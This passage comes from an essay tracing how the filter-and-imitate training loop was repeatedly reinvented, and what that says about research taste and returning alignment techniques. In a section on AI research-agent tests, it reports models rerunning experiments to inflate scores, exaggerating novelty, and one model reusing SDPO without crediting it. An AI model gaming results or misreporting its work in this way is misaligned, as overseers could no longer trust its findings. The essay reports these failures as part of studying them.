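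The citation evidence for inheritance is much weaker in work on language models. Singh and colleagues cite no paper on the cross-entropy method, and neither do Davis and Recht in their seven references. Anthony and colleagues had not cited the method in their earlier work on game playing either.

Some of the links that do exist depended on particular people. Shie Mannor co-wrote both the tutorial and the 2003 paper that brought the cross-entropy method to policy search. Rishabh Agarwal was responsible for writing the ReST-EM paper, in which Singh and colleagues cite an earlier semantic parsing paper he co-wrote as an example of iterative maximum likelihood. They also thank Tom Le Paine, who co-wrote the original ReST paper, for comments on a draft.

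Singh and colleagues could also have found the link to the cross-entropy method through a researcher they cite. Mohammad Norouzi co-wrote the 2018 paper on program synthesis that noted the resemblance, and they cite three other papers he co-wrote, but not that one.

### Journals and vocabularies

The two 1997 papers appeared in separate journals, which helps to explain why they did not influence each other, but this kind of separation explains less about later years. Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat presented the cross-entropy method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2003. Peters and Schaal presented reward-weighted regression at the same conference in 2007 without citing the cross-entropy method.

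Szita and Lőrincz published their Tetris result in *Neural Computation*, where Dayan and Hinton's paper had appeared nine years earlier. ModelDB, a computational neuroscience database, has what appears to be the Tetris paper's reference list. Its eleven entries include the cross-entropy tutorial and a paper on natural policy gradients, but not Dayan and Hinton's paper.

Differences in vocabulary may have mattered more. The likelihood-ratio method, a standard tool in simulation, estimates how a change in settings would affect a system's average result. Kocsis and Szepesvari (2006) pointed out that policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning are specialised versions of it. Rubinstein had called it the score function method in the title of a 1993 book. Researchers in the two fields had therefore been using closely related gradient estimates under different names since the early 1990s.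 Kocsis and Szepesvari knew both fields, and the search rule that Anthony and colleagues later built into expert iteration comes from a 2006 paper of theirs.

Missing a connection to older work can leave open a question that the older work would help answer. Davis and Recht write that the logarithmic objective has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood unless a question has only one correct answer. Dayan and Hinton's approach suggests such an interpretation even when there are several, because it treats only the success as observed. The log-likelihood of a success is then the logarithm of the pass rate, however many answers are correct. This would not fully settle Davis and Recht's doubt, because nobody has observed a success on every question, and someone could reasonably ask why a model should fit imagined data.

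### Different sampled objects

The cross-entropy method is well known for sampling settings, such as the weights of a Tetris program. This use is impractical for large networks, so a language-model researcher who knew of no other would have had good reason to ignore the method.

However, the version that samples actions is close to training a language model to imitate its own best answers. De Boer and colleagues describe this version in a late section on further developments in the tutorial. They contrast it with Q-learning because it learns the policy directly, without passing value estimates back from later situations to earlier ones. The most relevant part of the method was in print, but a reader looking for ways to train a neural network on text was unlikely to find it there.

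Expert iteration and RAFT differ in the same way. Anthony and colleagues sampled positions and copied a search over moves, while Dong and colleagues sampled whole answers and copied the best one. The resemblance is obvious only when both methods are reduced to a policy, a better source of samples and an imitation step.

### Names and credit

The names also make related work harder to find. "Cross-entropy" comes from the mathematics of the fit, "expert iteration" describes the teacher, "rejection sampling" describes the filter, and "Self-Taught Reasoner" describes the intended result, so a search for one term will not reliably turn up the others.

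Researchers may also choose new names because a named method attracts more credit than a variation on an old one. We can't determine motives from the papers, but they show that a method can get a new name for a small difference. Singh and colleagues compare ReST-EM with ReST, STaR and RFT on eight features. Five concern the procedure, such as whether training restarts from the original model. The other three concern the experiments: whether they used large models, whether larger models gained more, and whether they included tests on other tasks.

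The new name, "ReST-EM", is defensible, though. Restarting from the original model made a real difference to performance on a separate programming test, and a distinct name lets other researchers say which version they used. Unlike "RAFT", it also includes the name of the method it builds on.

Davis and Recht, by contrast, chose not to coin an acronym and called their general recipe "Algorithm 1". They joke about the number of variants by referring readers to references 8 to 621, although their list ends at seven. Their choice avoids adding to the clutter of names, but it doesn't connect the old ones, and "Algorithm 1" is hard to search for.

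### A loop that is easy to derive

The simplest explanation for the repeated reinvention is that the filter-and-imitate loop is easy to work out. Researchers have derived it from importance sampling, from a bound on the expected reward and from ordinary imitation learning. Dong and colleagues gave one of the shortest derivations. They began with an ideal model that always gives the highest-scoring answer. No one can search every possible answer, so they took the best of several samples, trained the model on it and repeated the process.

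A competent researcher could follow any of these arguments in an afternoon, and perhaps invent one in not much longer. Someone who has just invented one has little reason to search another field's literature for it. This explanation also fits the near-simultaneous cases. By 2023, language models could produce some good answers, reward models could rank them, and code for supervised fine-tuning was widely available. PPO's memory demands also gave researchers a practical reason to want a simpler method.

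The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the authors do not record how long the idea took them. It also does not explain the whole pattern. Classification-based policy iteration is nearly as easy to derive, yet the two groups who published it in 2003 each mentioned the other's work. Easy ideas are more likely to appear twice, but contact between researchers still affects whether anyone notices the repetition.

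### Would the old remedy have worked?

Missing an earlier paper matters most when that paper contains something useful. Premature convergence may be an example. Szita and Lőrincz countered it by adding noise in 2006, and language-model researchers encountered it again, as entropy loss, in 2025.

Others had dealt with the problem in between. AlphaGo Zero used noise, while Anthony and colleagues used a term in their search formula that makes the program try every available move at least once, so the apprentice never completely disregards a move. They did not know whether noise would also have helped. Their 9×9 board allows at most 81 moves, so trying each one takes less than 1% of a search with 10,000 simulations. A language model can write far too many different answers for a program to try them all.

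The Tetris remedy doesn't transfer directly to language models either. Szita and Lőrincz added noise to the distribution of a player's weights, and a player with slightly different weights can still play the game. If a language model chose a random token 1% of the time, a 500-token answer would contain about five random choices, and only 0.7% of answers would contain none. Most of the added variety would be nonsense, which the filter would reject.

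A closer equivalent would be to draw some answers from the original model. In the earlier example, the correct answers A and B start with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. If training has gone so far that the model always answers A, and each sample has a 10% chance of coming from the original model, B has probability 0.002 per sample. A batch of ten then has about a 2% chance of including B, so B returns once every 50 rounds on average. The mixture lowers the pass rate during sampling from 100% to 91%, but the finished model would not need it.

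Dong and colleagues had already given RAFT two controls over variety in 2023. One was the sampling temperature, with higher values producing more diverse answers. The other was an optional change to the score used for ranking:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses points if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start. Suppose that A has risen from 0.08 to 0.95 and B from 0.02 to 0.05, that both have a reward of 1, and that $\beta = 0.1$. A's score is then 0.75 and B's is 0.91, so B wins whenever a batch contains both. This pushes against the loss of B, but it does nothing for a batch in which B never appears. Noise and penalties therefore do different jobs: noise can bring back a lost answer, while the penalty only protects one that still turns up.

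Some language-model work went against the advice from Tetris. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output less varied than sampling at a temperature of 1. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, which differ in a single token, and the model is four times as likely to produce A. Sampling at 0.7 raises that ratio to 7.2. If the model copied the samples exactly and the process were repeated, the ratio would reach 16.9 after two rounds and 56.9 after three. B's share of the correct answers would fall from 20% to 1.7%, even with unlimited samples.

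Singh and colleagues saw no such damage in practice. Their largest model solved more problems after training than before for every number of attempts they tried, although the advantage was usually greatest with one attempt. When they took the most common of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, training raised the model's accuracy from 44.0% to 48.8%. The procedure probably helped, because it used few rounds, restarted from the original model and capped the number of solutions per problem. The slowdown in RAFT++ came only after about 100 rounds. A warning from 2006 would have been of little use for the short loops of 2023 but more relevant to the long ones that followed.

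The older papers did not settle the question either. In 2005, De Boer and colleagues wrote that the cross-entropy method had avoided getting stuck in many applications, but that nobody understood well why. They suspected that random sampling and smoothing were responsible. The later Tetris experiments gave conflicting results on whether the noise should be constant or decreasing.

A researcher who knew this work would still have had to invent a suitable kind of noise for text. But they would have learned from it that repeatedly fitting to a few winners can use up the variety the search needs, even while scores are rising. This would have given them a reason to track the variety of a model's answers from the first round.

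## What the pattern says about research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and methods before the results are in. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year, which makes taste hard to acquire (Olah, 2021, *Research Taste Exercises*). As one substitute for this feedback, Olah suggests reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued directions that others ignored.

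Researchers have been adopting the filter-and-imitate loop or passing it over for about 30 years. Three pieces of advice seem to follow from this history, though it only partly supports each one: to try the simplest method early, to prefer methods that gain from more computation, and to start from a goal instead of from the latest papers.

### Starting with the simplest method

Tetris is the best argument for trying simple methods first. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) describes a fixed set of features that researchers had used with value functions, policy gradients and linear programming. The noisy cross-entropy method scored about 50 times as high as any of those methods with the same features, so better features cannot explain the gap. In *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (2015), a mathematically more sophisticated relative of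 the policy gradient still cleared only about 14,000 lines with these features, while all ten of Thiery and Scherrer's cross-entropy runs with constant noise had cleared at least 100,000. Rubinstein had published the optimisation version of the cross-entropy method in 1999, seven years before Szita and Lőrincz tried it on Tetris.

But the simplest version of the method adds no noise, and Thiery and Scherrer's runs without noise stalled at 3,000 lines or fewer. A researcher who had tried that version in 2000 would have seen results no better than a value function's and might reasonably have dropped it. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, Schulman (2020) writes that a promising idea can appear not to work at all because one detail is wrong, and that in his experience researchers give up on promising ideas too early more often than they persist too long. Trying the simplest method early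 is therefore useful only if the researcher also finds out why it failed.

In 2024 Havrilla and colleagues found that filtering did about as well as PPO or better when training language models on school mathematics, but later comparisons favoured methods that also learn from failures, such as GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) goes further with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). When a program crashes, the computer usually returns an error message, which a filter reduces to a zero. SDPO gives the message to the model, which then acts as its own teacher, so a failed attempt gives detailed guidance on what to change. STaR's hints and Constitutional AI's revisions work in a similar way.

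Schulman, who developed PPO, offers the rule of thumb that a 10% improvement should take about two lines of code, while a 50% improvement can justify ten. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, GRPO raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from RAFT's 49.9% to 53.9%, a relative gain of 8%. GRPO's main addition, its adjustment of the rewards within each group, takes about two lines. PPO needs an extra network and scored slightly below RAFT++. By Schulman's rule, GRPO's additions were worthwhile on these problems and PPO's were not.

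The essay *Two rules for good research taste* gives a related warning against "methods with attractive equations". The warning does not help much here, because value functions and the derivation of the cross-entropy method from importance sampling both have attractive equations.

### More computation or better-suited tools

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that use more computation. Building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the program as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where the same pattern appeared 20 years later.

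In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues instead that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One example is backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. Hooker dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, but deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began training them on graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

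The two accounts differ on when the loop should reappear. If Sutton is right, it should return wherever drawing many samples becomes practical, and its advantage over methods built on human knowledge should grow with the computing budget. If Hooker is right, it should return in clusters, soon after suitable tools become common, and become less common when a rival method gets better tools.

AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and a vast amount of computation, fits Sutton's account well. Tetris fits less well, because most of the later improvement came from features that people designed. Language models are also an awkward case, because Sutton favours methods that keep improving as computation becomes very plentiful, but Havrilla and colleagues saw no further gain after two rounds, and Singh and colleagues saw none after the first round on programming tasks. A plain filter soon runs out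 of new answers to select, however much computation it has. Search, harder problems or a better source of feedback can give the method more to learn from.

The cluster of 2023 is easier to explain with Hooker's account. RAFT, RFT, ReST, ReST-EM and the Llama 2 recipe all appeared that year, when code for supervised fine-tuning was common and PPO strained the memory of most machines. As GRPO spread, the filter-and-imitate loop became a baseline or an intermediate stage. This change fits Hooker's account because GRPO drops PPO's extra network for predicting reward, but it would also fit if GRPO were simply the better method.

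Neither account explains 1997, when the loop appeared twice as mathematics, without new hardware to prompt it. Every period had some problem small enough for the loop, from five-link networks to Tetris to Hex, so it did not have to wait decades for suitable hardware as backpropagation did. Hardware seems to have affected which field used the loop next more than whether it worked.

The dates alone can't settle the question. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can shape hardware too, and cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's observation that the prevailing style of research shapes the development of new tools. Fine-tuning code, for example, was common in 2023 because the field already trained its models to imitate text. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls hardware's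 effect on research double-edged because it speeds up work on ideas that run well on existing machines and can delay the others. A researcher has good reason to try an easy-to-run method first, but that ease is weak evidence that the method is the best available.

### Working from a goal or from the literature

Schulman distinguishes two ways of choosing what to work on. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper and thinks of an improvement. In goal-driven research, someone picks a new capability, tries the existing methods, and then develops better ones. Schulman recommends the goal-driven approach for most people, because idea-driven researchers read the same papers, get similar ideas, and often duplicate one another's work.

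Schulman's example is the goal of teaching a simulated humanoid to run. After DeepMind's success on Atari games, many researchers turned to improving Q-learning, the method behind it. Schulman had already decided that Q-learning was a poor fit for running and stayed with policy gradients, which eventually led to PPO.

The loop's history supports the claim that different goals lead to different discoveries. Rubinstein wanted to estimate the probability of rare failures, so he developed a rising threshold. Kober and Peters wanted to avoid damaging a robot, so they added noise to the parameters of the movement instead of to the robot's actions. Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to learn from questions it got wrong, so they gave it hints.

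But having a goal did not prevent duplication. Anthony et al. and DeepMind built the same loop for different games, and Dong et al. arrived at a version of expert iteration while looking for an alternative to PPO that used fewer computing resources. People who start from a goal seem likely to duplicate older work in a field they don't read, whereas the risk in following the literature is duplicating contemporaries. This is only an inference, since researchers rarely explain in their papers how they chose their projects.

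Schulman's advice on reading might reduce the second risk. He recommends that researchers early in their careers divide their reading about evenly between textbooks and papers, because a good textbook presents decades of ideas in a single notation. He also recommends doctoral theses for their overviews of a field. Kober's thesis, which grouped several of the robotics methods under one name, would have helped a reader more than the 2026 robotics textbook, which presents the approach as recent.

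### Simple methods that failed

All of this advice comes from studying a method that people noticed because it worked, so it is open to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from successes without counting the failures. The researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his best work came from ideas that others had called useless or uninteresting. Olah replied that he saw much truth in this but warned of the same bias.

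Suppose researchers revive 200 simple old methods and try 50 complicated new ones, and 10 of each succeed. A history of the successes would contain equal numbers of both, even though the complicated methods had four times the success rate.

The loop has sometimes failed, for example in reward-weighted regression on whole robot movements, reward weighting in general training on text, STaR with GPT-2, and imitation alone with the larger of Polu and Sutskever's provers. These failures are a biased sample too, because most were published as comparisons in papers whose main method worked, and they concern only this loop. For a fair test, a researcher would list simple methods without regard to their later success, for example from the contents of an old textbook. The researcher would then find every attempt to revive each one and compare the success rate with that of more complicated methods from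 the same period. Abandoned attempts would be the hardest to find. Schulman advises researchers to write down their ideas and experiments every day, and such notebooks would be better evidence than published papers.

Simple methods can be worth trying early even if most of them fail. If a simple method takes a day to try and has a 5% chance of saving 60 days of work on a complicated one, it saves three days on average for each day spent.

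### Inventing a method the models had not seen

Researchers have begun to measure research skill directly by giving AI models open problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human one. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

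On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. The improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them.

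While Epoch AI was preparing its results, the companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for that name, but it never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also began to implement SDPO, then abandoned it after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

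A higher score on this test can therefore come from recall, with no improvement in taste. Astra did not have to judge which of many ideas was promising, because it already knew one that was. The test also shows that a write-up can reveal little about where an idea came from. Astra's method would look unconnected to SDPO if judged by its citations alone, like several of the human papers in this history. The record of Astra's work shows the connection, but no such record exists for the human authors.

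The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of carrying out an idea, not just poor taste, because models that knew the answer still couldn't fully reproduce it. Fable 5.1's decision to drop SDPO looks more like poor judgement, and it resembles the habit Schulman warns against of giving up on promising ideas. The comparison with humans is also harsh, because Epoch AI chose a paper whose method had worked. Most human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably not have invented anything as good.

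Models do better when each idea is quick to test. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. When scoring is fast and exact, a model can try many ideas and keep the best, so it needs less skill at predicting which will work.

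### Dropping good ideas too soon

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer matches what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

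On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. Their starting ideas were also reasonable, and the reviewers said the ideas resembled their own first approaches.

The agents' main weakness was deciding which ideas to keep. They began with the most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the result was poor, and moved on to something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that no method of the kind could work. It never went back to them, although it had 110 hours left before its original deadline. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed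 that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

In these experiments, the agents were better at producing ideas than at judging how much evidence it takes to reject one. That judgment would also have mattered to someone whose first cross-entropy run on Tetris stalled at 3,000 lines. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause of the agents' shortcomings. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of a first conclusion.

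The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But a repeat of the data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

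The agents could request reviews from other AI systems, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers through reinforcement learning. The reviewer would be the filter and research papers the samples. But the agents' own review tool rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and a filter that accepts nothing leaves nothing to imitate. Since both final papers deserved rejection, this doesn't show whether the tool can recognise good work. A more lenient outside reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its review too much weight.

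## Predicting which alignment techniques will return

The reasons researchers kept adopting the filter-and-imitate loop should help predict which alignment techniques will return, if those reasons also apply to other techniques. Here, a technique returns when researchers adopt it again after a gap or in a new field, even under a new name.

The loop's history suggests four conditions:

1. The technique needs only a sampler and a score. The loop requires nothing else, so it could move from network failures to Tetris to mathematics.
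2. It reuses standard training code. The imitation step is ordinary supervised training, which every language-model developer already runs.
3. It improves when the base model improves. A better model produces more successes to imitate.
4. People can explain it without the vocabulary of its first field. "Copy your best attempts" mentions neither rare events nor robots.

### Imitation in the learner's own situations

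Learner-driven imitation is the closest parallel to the loop. It addresses the problem that Guo and colleagues met on Atari games in 2014, where an imitator's mistakes led it into situations its teacher had never reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had proposed the remedy they used, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The paper appeared at a conference in 2011. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

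1. Train a policy on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches.
3. Add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the learner makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert reaches. In the worst case, ordinary imitation's total loss exceeds the expert's by $T^2\varepsilon$. If the learner has the same error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the excess is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and $u = 1$, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

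DAgger beat earlier methods on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. It was seldom used for text generation until *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic, this improved the students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did.

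Agarwal and colleagues say they drew on imitation learning, so they inherited the idea rather than rediscovering it. The 12-year gap probably has to do with who can serve as the expert. A person can't say how they would have continued after every mistake in thousands of long answers, but a large model can grade every token of an answer in one pass.

In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, named DAgger as an inspiration and made the method easy to copy. It scores each token $y_t$ that the student writes by

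$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)},$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.8 and the student 0.2, the score is 1.39. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, the score is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. These negative scores place the method outside filter-and-imitate training. Many reinforcement-learning programs already compute a similar quantity to keep a model close to its starting point, so Thinking Machines could describe the new method as a "one-line change" that swaps in the teacher.

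The post also publicised a result from the Qwen3 team, which develops a family of open models. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the team reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% when it instead used 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Distillation needs less compute only if a strong teacher already exists.

Adoption was fast after that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding with fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging more than ten of these teachers into one student through on-policy distillation. This distillation "entirely replaced" the previous version's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. *MOPD* (2026) describes a similar merger for a model with 309 billion parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) describes one with seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2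 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) announced that an existing training framework now included the method, alone or combined with GRPO or PPO.

Learner-driven imitation meets all four conditions, if the teacher's probabilities count as a score.

### Labels in place of a filter

Conditioning on outcome labels dates from about 2019, when upside-down reinforcement learning and reward-conditioned policies appeared. It returned in the 2021 Decision Transformer, in the "good" and "bad" markers that Korbak and colleagues added to training text in 2023, and then in robotics.

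Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a robot model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Their recipe, RECAP, has three steps:

1. Run the robot and record whether each attempt succeeded. A person may take over to correct mistakes.
2. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how far each moment is from success.
3. Use these predictions to label each action good or bad, and train the policy on all the data with the labels as an extra input.

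The robot then acts with the label set to "good". The label can also be strengthened:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose an action makes up 10% of the policy's choices in some situation but 20% of the choices labelled good. Setting $\beta = 1$ doubles its probability, and setting $\beta = 2$ quadruples its weight before rescaling. With $\beta = 1$, the result is the success-conditioned distribution, where success means a good label.

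Amin and colleagues rejected weighted regression, the family that includes reward-weighted regression, because it throws away or nearly ignores much of the data. They call it "a kind of filtered imitation technique". Policy gradients were also awkward because their type of network doesn't readily give the probability of an action. RECAP more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The human corrections in RECAP are a form of DAgger, so two old techniques returned in the same system.

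Other robotics groups soon built on RECAP. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, used it as a baseline and labelled moments above the 70th percentile as positive. *ALIGN* (2026) lists several more variants. The return has been less prominent in language models. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes the 2023 markers as an early success and mentions later work that combined special tokens with rewriting the text.

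RECAP breaks the sampler-and-score condition, because it needs a trained value function as well. It meets the other three.

### Probes, steering and sparse dictionaries

Two techniques from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, also returned without meeting the sampler-and-score condition. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction in a network's internal activations and uses it to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probes under that name in 2016 to study image classifiers. Steering uses the same kind of direction to control a model. An engineer finds the average difference between the model's activations on, say, honest and dishonest text, and adds it to the activations while the model runs. Dung and Mai describe a 2023 version called representation engineering, which can change behaviour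 with very little retraining.

Sparse dictionary learning is older. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain how the visual system might represent images. The aim is to write each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary $D$:

$$\min_{D,\,f}\ \lVert h - Df\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. Since 2023, researchers have used networks called sparse autoencoders to apply versions of this objective to language models, hoping that each direction stands for one concept.

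Probes and sparse autoencoders both need a model's activations, which any developer already has. A probe requires little more than a standard classifier, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that someone has to train. It is unclear whether either technique improves as models do. Dung and Mai warn that representation engineering may fail if important behaviour isn't tied to stable internal representations, and that sparse autoencoders are hard to scale and evaluate.

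### Two that stalled and one that came back anyway

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The proposal assumes that arguing for a truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. Debate needs only a sampler and a score, and it is easy to understand. But Dung and Mai point out that debate, like iterated amplification, assumes a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, which is not true of today's language models. The judge also doesn't improve as the debaters do.

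Debate has barely returned to training. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) mentions one recent distillation method, MAD-OPD, that uses debate-style feedback from several models. Whether this counts as a return depends on how much of the 2018 debate proposal a method must keep, including whether it needs a human judge.

Scheduled sampling is a clearer failure. It appeared in 2015 to fix the problem that DAgger addresses. During training, some of the preceding words come from the model instead of the reference text, so the model gets used to its own output. The method is simple and changes the standard code only slightly. Zhang mentions it as an early response, but the industrial systems in the survey use on-policy distillation.

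The likely reason is that scheduled sampling gives the model a bad training target after it makes a mistake. Suppose the reference text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model has written "Berlin is the capital of". Scheduled sampling still trains it to write "France", while a teacher model given the same words would predict "Germany".

PPO with a critic came back even though it is complicated. The critic is an extra network that predicts reward, which GRPO does not use. According to Zhang, the developers of GLM-5.2 moved back from group comparisons to PPO with a critic in 2026. Their model was working on very long tasks, where comparing whole attempts gives little information about which step went wrong.

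### How well the conditions fit

All seven techniques meet the vocabulary condition, so it can't separate the ones that returned from the ones that didn't. The table shows the other three conditions.

| Technique | First form | Later forms | Only a sampler and a score | Standard code | Improves with the model | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner-driven imitation | DAgger, 2011 | On-policy distillation, 2023–2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
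| Outcome labels | Upside-down reinforcement learning, 2019 | Decision Transformer, 2021; text markers, 2023; RECAP, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probes and steering | Probes, 2016 | Representation engineering, 2023 | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Model of vision, 1996 | Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes |
| PPO with a critic | 2017 | GLM-5.2, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
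| Debate | 2018 | Debate-style distillation, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Barely |
| Scheduled sampling | 2015 | None in the systems Zhang reviews | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The sampler-and-score condition is a poor predictor of which techniques return. Only one of the five that returned fully meets it, while both that stalled do. Reusing standard code is a better predictor, but scheduled sampling, which stalled, also meets that condition. Improving with the base model is the only condition that neither stalled technique fully meets, and three of the five that returned do.

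The individual histories suggest instead that a technique tends to return when it seems to fix a weakness in the current standard method and someone finds an easier way to supply the input that was hardest to get. Group comparisons worked poorly on long tasks, so PPO's critic became worth the extra computation. Large models replaced the human expert in DAgger. Debate, as proposed, still needs people to judge every argument.

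### Reasons for doubt

Seven cases are very few, and these explanations came after the outcomes were known. A useless condition with a 50% chance of matching each case would still match at least five of the seven 23% of the time. Someone who tried four such conditions would have a 64% chance of finding one that matched that well.

The record also depends on what counts as the same technique. Debate has returned if debate-style distillation counts as debate. Outcome labels have a weaker record if RECAP's value function makes it too different from a reward-conditioned policy. Names aren't enough to decide whether two techniques are the same. Zhang found that in on-policy distillation, the same name can cover several different updates, and methods with different names can change the same part of the update.

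Publication is also uneven. Most of the documented uses of on-policy distillation come from developers who release their models' weights and technical reports. Developers of closed models describe their training in much less detail. They may routinely use techniques that seem to have disappeared, or not use some that are common in published reports.

Finally, the list leaves out techniques that nobody remembers, which is the same survivorship problem that affects lessons about research taste.

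### Convenience and merit

Even a reliable forecast of which alignment techniques will return would not show which are worth reviving. A technique that reuses standard code and needs no special vocabulary fits well into mainstream machine learning, but it can do so without making AI any safer.

Ngo (2026) argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that this fit has been overrated. An ontology is a basic set of concepts. Mainstream researchers used to think of goals as reward functions, so they had little use for ideas such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). These ideas later turned out to describe language models well. Ngo thinks alignment researchers lost time, and sometimes confused themselves, by translating their ideas into mainstream terms. Ngo calls the 2023 work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a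 stronger one, "unpromising from the get-go" because it stayed within the mainstream concepts. Ngo argues that real progress comes from developing a different set of concepts until it can replace the old one.

Ngo doesn't discuss recurring techniques, but the argument applies to them. If researchers keep returning to methods that suit their existing tools, the repetition is evidence that those methods are convenient, and researchers may never try the ideas that alignment most needs.

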